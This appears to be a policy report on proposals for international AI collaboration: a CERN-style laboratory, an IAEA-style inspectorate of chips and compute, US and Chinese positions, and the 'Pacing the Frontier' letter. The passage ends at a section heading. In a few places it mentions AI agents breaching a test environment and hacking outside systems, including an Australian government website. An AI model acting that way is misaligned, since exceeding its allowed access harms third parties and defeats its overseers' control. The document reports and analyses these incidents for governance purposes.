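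The superchips would sit on at most five campuses. Chips must constantly exchange results during a large training run, and long distances between them slow the work. The plan allows about 40,000 superchips per campus, which Juijn and colleagues thought would be enough to train models as large as those the leading companies were then developing. They expected each member state to want a share of the hardware, and warned that splitting it up as a compromise would waste most of the money. The Centre for Future Generations has argued for concentrating people too, noting that the leading companies combined huge computing infrastructure with dense clusters of researchers.

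The budget is 30 to 35 billion euros over three years. Juijn and colleagues break down their central estimate of 31.5 billion as follows:

| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| Superchips | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion |
| 3,000 staff, at an average of €500,000 a year each | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
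| Other operations | €1 billion |

Recalculating from their stated assumptions gives more for connections and less for energy, but almost exactly the same total.

That is 10.5 billion euros a year, or a little over 12 billion dollars at 1.15 to 1.20 dollars to the euro. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about 725 billion dollars on capital projects in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), so the laboratory would cost about 1.7 per cent as much per year, or roughly six days of their spending. The companies' figure includes data centres that serve ordinary cloud customers, which makes the laboratory's share look smaller, while the laboratory's figure includes salaries and electricity, which makes it look larger.

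Juijn and colleagues propose that their laboratory run three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches to trustworthy AI, rather than compete with the American companies on the companies' own methods. These approaches might include systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour, or methods for finding out what goes on inside a model. They argue that companies tend to copy one another, so a public body could try what the companies neglect. If none of it worked, the laboratory could rent out its chips. This plan is a reasonable answer to the spending gap if one of the neglected approaches turns out to be cheap. If that approach needs as much compute as the current one, which Juijn and colleagues think likely, the spending gap would still be a problem.

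*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up plan, covers governance. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund outside teams, as at the American defence research agency DARPA, while in-house teams would do the work that needed more security. Member countries would keep ultimate control through a board of representatives, and two expert boards would advise on the mission and on the scaling and release of models. The founders would be EU and European Economic Area members and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Petropoulos and colleagues are encouraged by DeepSeek, a Chinese company that did well with relatively modest resources, though their think tank has pointed out elsewhere that DeepSeek's efficiency still required billions of dollars of infrastructure.

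### EDIRAS, RAISE and the argument over the name

In 2024 the European Commission's scientific advisers had suggested something more modest. Their European Distributed Institute for AI in Science, or EDIRAS, would give researchers in every field the computing power, data and expert help to use AI in their work. It was not meant to compete with OpenAI. Science|Business reported criticism of its scope, its budget and the plan to spread it across several places. CLAIRE and euRobotics, a robotics association, asked for 100 billion euros over six years, or nearly 17 billion a year, well above the Centre for Future Generations budget. A Commission source thought the most likely outcome was a small pilot within Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, with expansion from 2028.

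The Commission has since taken roughly that course. In late 2025 it launched a pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, as a virtual institute that coordinates existing funds, computers and researchers. It intends to expand RAISE under the EU budget that starts in 2028. The think tank Centre for Future Generations warned in *The RAISE trilemma* that without focus the initiative could become "everything and nothing at once". It recommended an independent institution with a central hub for foundational research and a network of programmes around Europe.

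Hoos and Irgens object to the name itself. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI, and the Commission has described later initiatives as "akin" to one. According to Hoos and Irgens, these amount to a series of supercomputers and a bundle of research grants. CERN, by contrast, has six features that they consider essential:

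- a treaty between governments
- independence from industry, single nations and the Commission, with public money only
- both a scientific and a political delegate from each member
- large, stable, long-term funding
- a single place where people and machines come together
- scientists who visit and then take their knowledge home

Hoos and Irgens want their own field to get the money, but the list is a fair test. The RAISE pilot lacks at least the treaty, the independence and the single site. The Centre for Future Generations design does better because it concentrates people and machines. However, it would accept private co-funding, and Petropoulos and colleagues would set it up as a Joint Undertaking, a body created under existing EU law. That would be quicker than negotiating a treaty, but it would tie the laboratory more closely to the EU institutions than Hoos and Irgens would like.

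### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

The IAEA opened in Vienna in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the agency check their nuclear material. The check resembles a stocktake. Each country declares its material and where it is, and plant operators keep books on everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors compare the books with the country's reports. They count containers, weigh some of them, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory. Then they calculate whether anything is missing:

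*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30. It should have 90 left. If inspectors measure 89.6, then 0.4 kilograms are unaccounted for. Some plutonium always sticks in pipes and no scale is perfect, so the inspectors check whether the gap is too big for these causes to explain. The agency regards 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month. Between visits it relies on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

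Inspectors cannot find undeclared nuclear material by checking only what a country has declared. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency were visiting its declared sites, and the agency learned the extent of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. It then drew up an additional, voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and take swabs for traces of undeclared work. If they find a violation, the agency's board can report the country to the United Nations Security Council, though the agency cannot impose penalties itself.

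The IAEA also treats countries unequally. The NPT recognises five states with nuclear weapons, including the United States and China, and does not oblige them to accept full inspections, though they have voluntarily opened some civilian sites to inspectors. Copying that arrangement for AI would exempt the two countries where most leading developers work.

### What an AI inspectorate would count and inspect

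Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to plutonium, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a large cluster of them needs a big building and a lot of electricity. An inspectorate could keep a register of the chips' owners and locations, and visit data centres to check it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking chips and verifying their use so that signatories could enforce limits on the size of training runs. All four authors work at MIRI, which campaigns for such limits. Their agreement would halt dangerous advances while leaving people free to use today's safe applications.

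Inspectors would also have to estimate how much training had taken place. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, takes 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations as the size above which developers should report a training run and have the model tested. The sum is simple:

*training compute = number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity in use × seconds*

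A data centre with 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, performs 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second if training uses 40 per cent of its capacity. At that rate, it needs about 96 days to reach Belfield's threshold. A developer whose records show a 30-day run there has stayed well below the threshold, provided that the records are accurate and no other site worked on the same model. Checking those two conditions would probably take inspectors more effort than counting chips.

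*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, recommends auditing models above the threshold, the security that protects them and how their developers manage risk. National AI safety institutes would jointly oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. They would need far better access than the few days that outside testers often get now.

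The nuclear comparison fails in a few respects. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is today, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Juijn and colleagues noted that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cost 100 to 200 times less to use than the original GPT-4 of about 16 months earlier, with comparable performance. Price is an imperfect guide to efficiency, but a limit on compute would clearly need to be lowered regularly. A stocktake also wouldn't reveal the theft of a model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

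A register of chips would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach either. OpenAI was entitled to its chips and models, but the test environment failed. The containment body that 463 experts proposed in October would have been more relevant. The IAEA does comparable work alongside its inspections, publishing nuclear safety standards and sending experts to review how countries apply them.

### Whether a joint laboratory is a distraction

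Some people who want binding limits on AI think scientists should stop talking about a CERN for AI. They believe that AI could cause a catastrophe within months or years, and that governments lack the will to enforce limits more than they lack research. They consider a new European laboratory realistic, but expect that without a pause in AI development it would probably stay two or three generations behind the leading companies, which would carry on as before. In their view, an international centre that only tested models could not make a developer act on the results. They think merging all the leading companies into one project would make a real difference, but that the companies' chief executives would never accept it. They also argue that "let's build together" is a more attractive slogan than "stop", and that ministers can adopt it without restraining anyone.

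These critics want an international agreement on red lines first and an inspectorate to verify it soon afterwards. They cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, whose members tightened its controls as experts reviewed the evidence. They also cite the IAEA, but its history shows that an institution with modest powers can sometimes come first. The agency opened 11 years before governments concluded the NPT. It spent its early years promoting civilian nuclear technology, with only limited inspections, and took on its larger role when the treaty came.

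There is still a good research case for a joint laboratory that works on safety, though it does little to support one whose main purpose is to win back market share for Europe. In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, Frazier argues for putting international research on risk ahead of regulation, and criticises a 2024 US Senate plan for favouring innovation over such research. Inspectors would need research too. The London signatories asked for levels of cyber capability that would trigger a delayed release, and somebody has to invent tests that show whether a model has reached them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* likewise predicts that an international expert commission would struggle because the science of advanced AI is so undeveloped.

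Supporters can also argue that the two institutions need not compete for money. The IAEA's regular budget is roughly 400 million euros a year, about 4% of the yearly cost of the Centre for Future Generations laboratory, so an inspectorate of that size would add little to the total cost. But the critics have a point that the two compete for the time of ministers and well-known scientists.

A laboratory might even persuade countries to accept inspection. The NPT offered countries without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear power in return for promising not to acquire them. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American campaign group, proposed a similar bargain for AI. Only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices could import large numbers of chips. A single international facility would carry out all frontier training and share the resulting models under the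 inspectorate's supervision. This could be quite a good deal for a country with no leading AI company, but the companies and countries that are ahead would have to give up their lead.

The distraction argument is persuasive against a laboratory built to catch up, especially for anyone who expects a catastrophe soon. It is weaker against a safety laboratory, where it depends almost entirely on the second premise, that a lack of research is not the problem. The poor state of testing makes that premise doubtful.

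### Secrecy and military use

A joint laboratory that built frontier models could not keep CERN's promise to publish everything, because anyone who downloaded the weights could remove the safeguards. Juijn and colleagues propose openness "where responsible" and strict security elsewhere. The most capable models would probably be the least open, so scientists who had hoped for a second CERN would need clearance to see the most interesting work.

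The ban on military work would be harder still. Juijn and colleagues say their laboratory could improve responses to external threats in areas "such as cyberwarfare", which CERN's convention would rule out. A clause more like that of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, CERN's counterpart at Dubna in Russia, would not help much. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) notes that the Dubna institute declares its results can serve "only for peaceful purposes". But a model that finds software flaws so that a hospital can fix them will find the same flaws for an army. Members could agree not to take military contracts, but they could not easily stop one another from using what they had learned for military purposes.

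An inspectorate's staff would see inside every developer's dangerous models, though the inspectorate would own none itself. Each developer would worry that an inspector might carry ideas to a rival. Nuclear inspectors work under confidentiality rules, and countries may refuse particular individuals. AI companies would presumably want the same right of refusal, and might use it to keep out the most capable inspectors.

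### Concentration of power

The Future of Life Institute's single facility would end the race between developers by putting the most capable models in one place. It would affect Bengio's three dangers differently. A well-guarded site would make misuse by small groups less likely, but whoever controlled it would have more power than any company has today, and a single theft or bad decision would affect everyone. CERN's rule of one vote per member would spread formal control, though it is hard to imagine the United States accepting the same vote as Estonia over a technology it considers vital to its security.

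This concern applies less to the Centre for Future Generations laboratory, because it would be one developer among many. Its member board and expert boards would give the public more say than it has over most companies.

Inspectors can also have too much power. A body able to stop a training run could ruin a company, and governments would be tempted to use that power against foreign competitors. If the penalty were losing access to chips, the countries that design and make the chips would have the final say regardless of the voting rules. Separating inspection from decisions on penalties would help somewhat, as it does in the nuclear case, where inspectors report their findings and governments decide how to respond.

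### Speed

CERN was founded almost five years after de Broglie's message, and its first accelerator started up three years after that. Supporters of an AI laboratory can point to the interim council of 1952, which let planning begin well before the treaty was complete. A similar council might save a year or two. Juijn and colleagues wanted a laboratory that would be competitive by 2026, but in that year the Commission had only a pilot institute with no frontier machines. A plan based on one year's chips will look small by the time several parliaments have approved it.

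An inspectorate would require less construction than a joint laboratory, but more governments would have to agree to it. Belfield expects his proposed institutions to take "years or decades", though he thinks governments can build them gradually and have already begun through national rules. That would be fast enough if dangerous abilities arrive gradually. Those who fear a catastrophe within a few years cannot count on either institution being ready, and would have to rely in the meantime on national law and what companies agree to do.

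### If the United States or China stayed out

Neither superpower was a member of CERN. The Soviet Union and its allies founded the Dubna institute in 1956, so Cold War physics had two international laboratories, and both did good science. An AI laboratory without the United States and China could probably do useful research too, since the bridge powers have many capable scientists. But it would have no authority over American or Chinese companies, and could influence them only if it discovered something they wanted to copy.

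Belfield proposes a joint project led by the US with its allies. It would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining projects and only then make agreements with adversaries. This order makes the early stages easier, but China would see its main rival assemble the strongest AI project in the world before anyone offered China terms, and it might well speed up its own work in response.

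An inspectorate could hardly work if either the United States or China stayed out, because its inspectors could not enter many of the most important data centres. Scher and colleagues accept this and propose an agreement led jointly by the two countries, though they acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

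## The view that nations and companies should keep control of their own AI

An international inspectorate would need the United States and China more than any other countries, but neither has shown much willingness to accept outside limits on its AI. People who defend this position can accept that AI is risky. They think national governments and the companies themselves can manage the risks better than an international body could, and that common rules would delay or prevent many of AI's benefits.

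### The American position and the White House accord

President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) adds that he has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the country back in its race with China. In the same speech he called AI "almost completely good", but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management. He objects to shared limits but is willing to cooperate on other matters. Four days earlier, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, India and Japan, had signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The declaration is part of an American-led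 initiative called Pax Silica.

At home the administration relies on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI.) Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump signed the accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

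The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the one-page accord's starting principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and then an outside auditor will check that this monitoring works, and an independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

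The promise about hacking is plainly a response to incidents like the Hugging Face breach. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. Two companies could therefore both pass after quite different tests. None of the four layers requires a company to publish an audit or to stop training after a bad one.

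The accord's defenders can point out that the companies signed it 11 weeks after the breach, a small fraction of the time it took to found CERN. Zuckerberg described it as a starting point for industry-wide standards, and the signatories accepted that governments might later turn its measures into law. But the companies moved quickly partly because they had little reason to haggle over promises that no court could enforce.

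### The Chinese position

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was asked about such calls and criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", which he said would only disrupt global governance of AI. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported his remarks in *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The ministry has also called AI's development a general trend that nobody can stop, and wants countries to work together on its risks instead of holding it back, according to РБК-Україна's *Китай слідом за Трампом не підтримує сповільнення розвитку ШІ*, a Ukrainian report based on NBC News.

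China enforces strict rules on AI at home but treats them as separate from international competition, and it remains reluctant to accept limits from outside, according to a Bloomberg assessment relayed in Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*. The American government regulates its companies much more lightly, but the two governments agree that each should decide for itself how much to regulate.

Chinese officials also have grounds to suspect the motives behind calls for a slowdown. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* notes that Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead and to tighten controls on exports of advanced AI technology to China. *Global Times*, a state-backed newspaper, called his proposal a "Cold War playbook". Some Chinese experts share their government's conclusion. In *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which reports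 the views of experts rather than the "leaders" in its headline, Kanchwala (2026) wrote in December that a number of them wanted innovation to continue alongside safety measures and global cooperation.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's main contribution to that cooperation is a new body based in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the United Nations Charter. It is therefore not a UN agency, but the Chinese government presents it as support for the UN, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing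 body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the founders.

Five more countries, including Iran and Viet Nam, signed the agreement on 31 July, and 38 had signed by November. China was the first to ratify it, and WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The Russian government accepted the agreement later that month. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) says the agreement took effect on 26 November, but gives the same date for Russia's own decree, so it is unclear whether WAICO formally existed by then.

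The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* noted that none of the original 29 countries belonged to the G7 group of rich democracies or the EU. China reportedly invited the European Commission to join, though the EU had already signed up to Pax Silica (Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*). Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, China's ambassador in Washington also publicly invited the United States.

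WAICO's planned work is compatible with the view that nations should keep control of their own AI, although it is an international body. When President Xi Jinping promoted the idea in 2025, he said that such an organisation could set governance rules, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. But the tasks described since then are exchanging experience and technology, aligning national strategies, running joint research and teaching, and helping poorer countries use AI. These are useful, especially for countries with few AI resources, but so far none would make WAICO a joint laboratory, limit what a Chinese company may train, or let foreigners inspect it.

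### The argument that competition produces benefits faster

Trump has compared giving up AI development to killing the goose that lays the golden eggs. A fuller version of the argument would be that nobody knows which approach to AI will work, so it is better for several companies to try different ones with their own money. Customers leave the companies that do badly, and the winners have to keep cutting prices, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o mini. An international body would have to agree on one approach before starting, and would struggle to abandon it once member states had paid for it.

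Delay also has victims, though they are hard to identify. The trade-off can be written as a simple condition. A delay saves lives on balance only if

*reduction in the chance of catastrophe > lives lost to the delay ÷ lives lost in the catastrophe*

Suppose, using invented figures, that AI would save 200,000 lives a year through better medicine, and that the feared catastrophe would kill 100 million people. A one-year delay is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. The two sides disagree about whether it would. People who think the catastrophe far-fetched, or who expect the rules to be useless, will doubt that any delay could achieve this, while people who put the chance at several per cent and trust the rules will think it easily could.

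The best reply is that competition rewards only what customers notice and pay for. Frazier gives the example of cars, whose dangers people learned about for decades mainly from accidents, because manufacturers competed on other things. Crash tests came when insurers realised that safer cars meant fewer claims. A hospital choosing between AI models can compare their prices and answers, but it has no particular reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to attack somebody else's network.

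Rivalry can also be wasteful. In the 1980s the United States planned its own giant particle accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider, at a cost of about $5 billion. In 1992 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding it, and Frazier thinks one likely reason was that CERN was working on a similar machine for almost an eighth of the cost. This example is less relevant to AI, because private investors are paying for most of the duplication.

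Developers can still compete under common rules, however, as carmakers do under shared safety standards. The argument is therefore much stronger against merging all the developers into one project than against requiring them all to pass the same test.

### The argument that a country that slows down hands the lead to a rival

Trump told Nvidia's Huang in September that the United States must beat China, and dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a "hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. A government that takes those fears seriously may still want to win the race if it concludes that a dangerous technology is safer in its own hands than in its rival's.

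Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, makes the reasoning precise. Suppose that each country can slow down or continue, and that each would most like to continue while the other slows. Its second choice is for both to slow, its third is for both to continue, and the worst outcome is to slow alone. Scoring these from 4 down to 1 gives:

| | China slows | China continues |
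|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | US 3, China 3 | US 1, China 4 |
| **US continues** | US 4, China 1 | US 2, China 2 |

The United States does better by continuing whether China slows (4 rather than 3) or continues (2 rather than 1). The same is true for China, so both continue and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing together. A plea from scientists does not change the scores in this prisoner's dilemma.

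The best reply is that the scores may be wrong. Suppose both governments believe that an uncontrolled race could end in disaster even for the winner. Each might then score slowing together at 4, being ahead alone at 3, both continuing at 2 and slowing alone at 1. With these scores, each does best by doing whatever the other does. If *p* is the chance that China slows, slowing gives the United States an average score of 4*p* + (1 − *p*), and continuing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Slowing is better when *p* is above one half. Scientists can help by persuading governments that the race is dangerous, which changes the scores, and by inventing ways to check compliance, which raises *p*.

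It is hard to tell which version is closer to the truth. Beijing criticised the calls for American companies to slow down, though it should have welcomed them if it saw only a race. That might mean it expected the restrictions to fall on China eventually, or that it did not want pressure to slow down itself. The two governments have since agreed to hold talks on AI. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, also reported the US Treasury secretary as saying that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. That agreement is not in any written statement from their meeting, so neither side can hold the other to exact words.

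The race argument is against slowing down alone. Most of the proposals from the scientists' dialogues and from supporters of an inspectorate are for countries to accept limits together and verify them. The argument applies to those proposals only if verification is impossible, or if one side would still rather win the race.

### The argument that elected governments answer to voters

When Trump calls regulation "globalist", he appeals to the idea that citizens should be able to remove whoever makes their laws. If Congress passes a bad AI law, Americans can elect people who will repeal it. They could not vote out the head of an international agency, and changing a treaty usually takes the consent of many other governments, some of which hold no free elections. If a world AI body gave each member one vote, as CERN does, Iran and Russia would each have as much say as Japan. The argument is especially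 strong for AI because many of the decisions depend on values, such as how much privacy to give up for better medicine, and countries can reasonably disagree about them.

One reply is that national elections make a government accountable to its own citizens, but AI systems can also harm people in other countries. AI agents from OpenAI broke into an Australian government website, among others, and Australians have no vote in American elections. At the launch of WAICO, Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a seat at the table (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

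The argument also gives companies very little support. Voters don't elect their boards, and under the White House accord a board committee decides whether a company has dealt with a problem. Anyone who believes in democratic control ought to want legislation. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, does, and has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. The Chinese government can defend its control of AI on grounds of national sovereignty, but hardly on democratic grounds.

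Elected governments can also choose whether to join a treaty, and they can usually leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to withdraw with three months' notice. Leaving an AI treaty would be harder if the treaty controlled the supply of chips, because a country that left might lose access to them. A treaty without such a penalty would be easier to reconcile with democracy, but countries could also ignore it more easily.

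### The argument that one pooled project could fail all at once

If one organisation did all frontier research, the worry about concentrated power would be greatest, and there would be no rival laboratory to notice a mistaken assumption. *Global Times* made a related accusation when it claimed that Amodei's real aim was to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" through "regulatory monopolies". An American could make the same complaint about a project run from Shanghai.

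Having several laboratories instead of one reduces the risk that nobody finds a reliable way to control advanced AI, but increases the risk that one of them causes a global accident. Suppose six laboratories work independently, each with a 50 per cent chance of finding a control method that everyone could use. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5<sup>6</sup>, or about 98 per cent, against 50 per cent for a single project. But if each also has a 2 per cent chance of an accident that harms the whole world, the chance of at least one such accident is 1 − 0.98<sup>6</sup>, or about 11 per cent, against 2 per cent for a single project.

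AI laboratories are not fully independent of each other, which weakens the case for having many. Companies copy each other's methods and hire each other's staff, and models from OpenAI and at least one other company have hacked outside systems. A single project might be more careful than six rivals because it would have no competitors to beat, but it might also be less careful because no rival could embarrass it.

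Few supporters of collaboration propose a single project, though the Future of Life Institute's plan comes close. An inspectorate or an agreed set of tests would leave the existing companies in place and competing. Power over AI is also already fairly concentrated, since six signatures were enough to cover most of the leading American developers.

### Frazier's case for international research before regulation

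Frazier, an American law professor, takes a position between national control and international rules. He thinks governments have been too quick to regulate, and that laws written without good evidence may become outdated or even make the technology worse. He wants a repeating cycle in which researchers study the risks and make recommendations, and regulators act on them and pay for the next round of research. American car safety already works this way. Accident reports lead to crash tests, regulators tighten the standards, and the next generation of cars faces harder tests.

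Frazier argues that the research has to be international because it needs money, expertise and independence that no single country is likely to provide. A proposed shared American research facility would have cost 2.6 billion dollars at the start, plus nearly 1 billion a year, and served about 19,000 users. Its planners wrote of maintaining "American dominance", and Frazier expects that researchers with such a mandate would feel pressure to neglect risks. He doubts that a CERN for AI would work in practice. He prefers something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which periodically brings experts together to assess the science, because it would be cheaper and would suit a field whose experts are spread around the world.

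Governments opposed to common rules could probably accept this form of collaboration most easily, since each would remain free to ignore the findings. But like a joint safety laboratory, it would depend on access to companies' models, and Frazier notes that OpenAI had complete discretion over what it disclosed about GPT-4. Governments may therefore have to pass at least one law, on access, before the research he wants can begin. Frazier was writing in September 2024, when waiting for better evidence seemed less risky than it did after the incidents of 2026.

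### Five questions that divide the views

The disagreement between supporters of scientist-led rules, of new institutions and of national or company control comes down to five questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. **How far do scientists agree?** Wide agreement would help those who want scientists to lead governments to common rules, while a deep split would make it more reasonable to leave decisions to each country or, as Frazier suggests, to do more research first.
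2. **Do the precedents transfer to AI?** The case for a laboratory or an inspectorate is stronger if CERN, the IAEA and earlier scientific restraint succeeded for reasons that also hold for AI, and national control looks more realistic if they depended on conditions that have gone.
3. **Who controls the resources?** If companies can do without the cooperation of scientists who disagree with them, company control will continue in practice, whereas scientists who can withhold something the companies need have a real chance of setting limits.
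4. **Can rival states share research safely?** An inspectorate becomes feasible if they can check each other's promises without giving away dangerous or valuable secrets, and if they cannot, the race argument for national control is hard to answer.
5. **Do governments listen?** A record of governments acting on scientific advice against their own short-term interests would support the optimists, and a record of polite neglect would suggest that scientists' agreement changes little unless someone else applies pressure.

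## How many scientists support international collaboration, and on what terms

Nobody knows what share of AI researchers supports international collaboration. More than a thousand people who work on AI signed statements in favour of some form of it in 2026, but they asked for different things, and the people who did not sign left no record of their views.

The evidence comes from open letters, surveys and expert panels. An open letter shows that certain people were willing to sign a specific statement, but not how many of their colleagues would refuse. A survey can estimate that if it samples people fairly and enough of them reply. An expert panel can show whether people with different backgrounds still agree after going through the evidence together, but not how common their views are.

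### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies, says the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and warns that AI might then advance faster than people can understand or control. It says that society may need to buy time, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and the means of slowing down together do not yet exist. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support international work on technical tools and forms of governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier".

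The open letter's signatories are asking for preparations for a slowdown that may never happen. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi thinks the drafters chose the word "pace" over "pause" or "shutdown" so that people could sign without agreeing on how bad the risks are or when to act.

The signatories did not agree on those points. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic said he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Jacob Coxon, then also at Anthropic, signed the same text and resigned in September, warning that AI developers thought the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Danny Sawyer of Google feared that a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a sudden reaction to a crisis. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what pacing meant.

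They also differed on international collaboration. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. His colleague Dylan Moore wanted the United States to keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advanced, which would rule out any agreement that could not be enforced. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, objected that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI. Jeff Klingner of Google hoped the letter would help, because coordination becomes possible once people in both countries and all the companies know that the others want to slow down. In terms of the race game, he expected the letter to raise each side's estimate of the chance that the other would slow down.

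But hardly any of the signatories came from Chinese companies. The software developer akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the launch-day list as *Pacing the Frontier*. Of its 1,134 names, 98 per cent came from four American companies: Anthropic (533), OpenAI (330), Google (191) and Meta (62). Chinese developers could have known about the letter, because the Chinese business newspaper Yicai reported it the next morning in 吕 (2026), *超千名全球AI从业者联名请求美政府支持国际合作，建立AI“刹车”机制*.

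The list includes some people who are not scientists, such as a recruiter, a content producer and a public-sector account executive. Fortune reported that the total had passed 1,200 a day later, and the blogger Willison put the total at 1,324 by early August.

Signing may not have taken much courage at some of these companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had helped to shape the wording. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, so their staff who signed were agreeing with their employers, and their signatures are weaker evidence of what they would say independently. But 267 people, almost a quarter of the launch-day total, signed anonymously, so some of them presumably still saw a risk in signing.

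Some critics thought the wording was too soft. Nate Soares of MIRI, which campaigns for limits on AI, welcomed the letter as progress but complained that it hid how worried many of its signatories were. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once. Milder wording probably attracted more signatures, but it also commits the signatories to less.

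### Why a signature count is not a share of the field

Thezvi also quotes a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures by the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn, a networking site:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
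| Total | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

A critic might conclude that 96 per cent of the staff rejected the letter. That doesn't follow, because two unknown numbers determine the result:

*share who signed = share who agree × share of those in agreement who sign*

The 4.2 per cent of the staff who signed the letter are consistent with almost any level of agreement between 10 and 80 per cent. If 80 per cent agreed with the letter, about one supporter in 19 signed it. If only 10 per cent agreed, about two in five did. How many supporters sign depends on who heard about the letter on its first day, whose manager had signed and who worried about their career. The organisers also seem to have concentrated on senior people, so the best-known scientists may be over-represented.

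The staff totals also don't represent the field well, because they include people who do no research and leave out nearly all researchers in universities, in government and in China.

Adding up the signatories of several letters would not solve the problem, because the same people often sign more than one. Dawn Song signed the July letter as a vice-president at Meta and co-wrote the September paper on automated AI research. The organisers of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* also list her as a signatory for three of the dialogues.

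### The September paper on automated AI research

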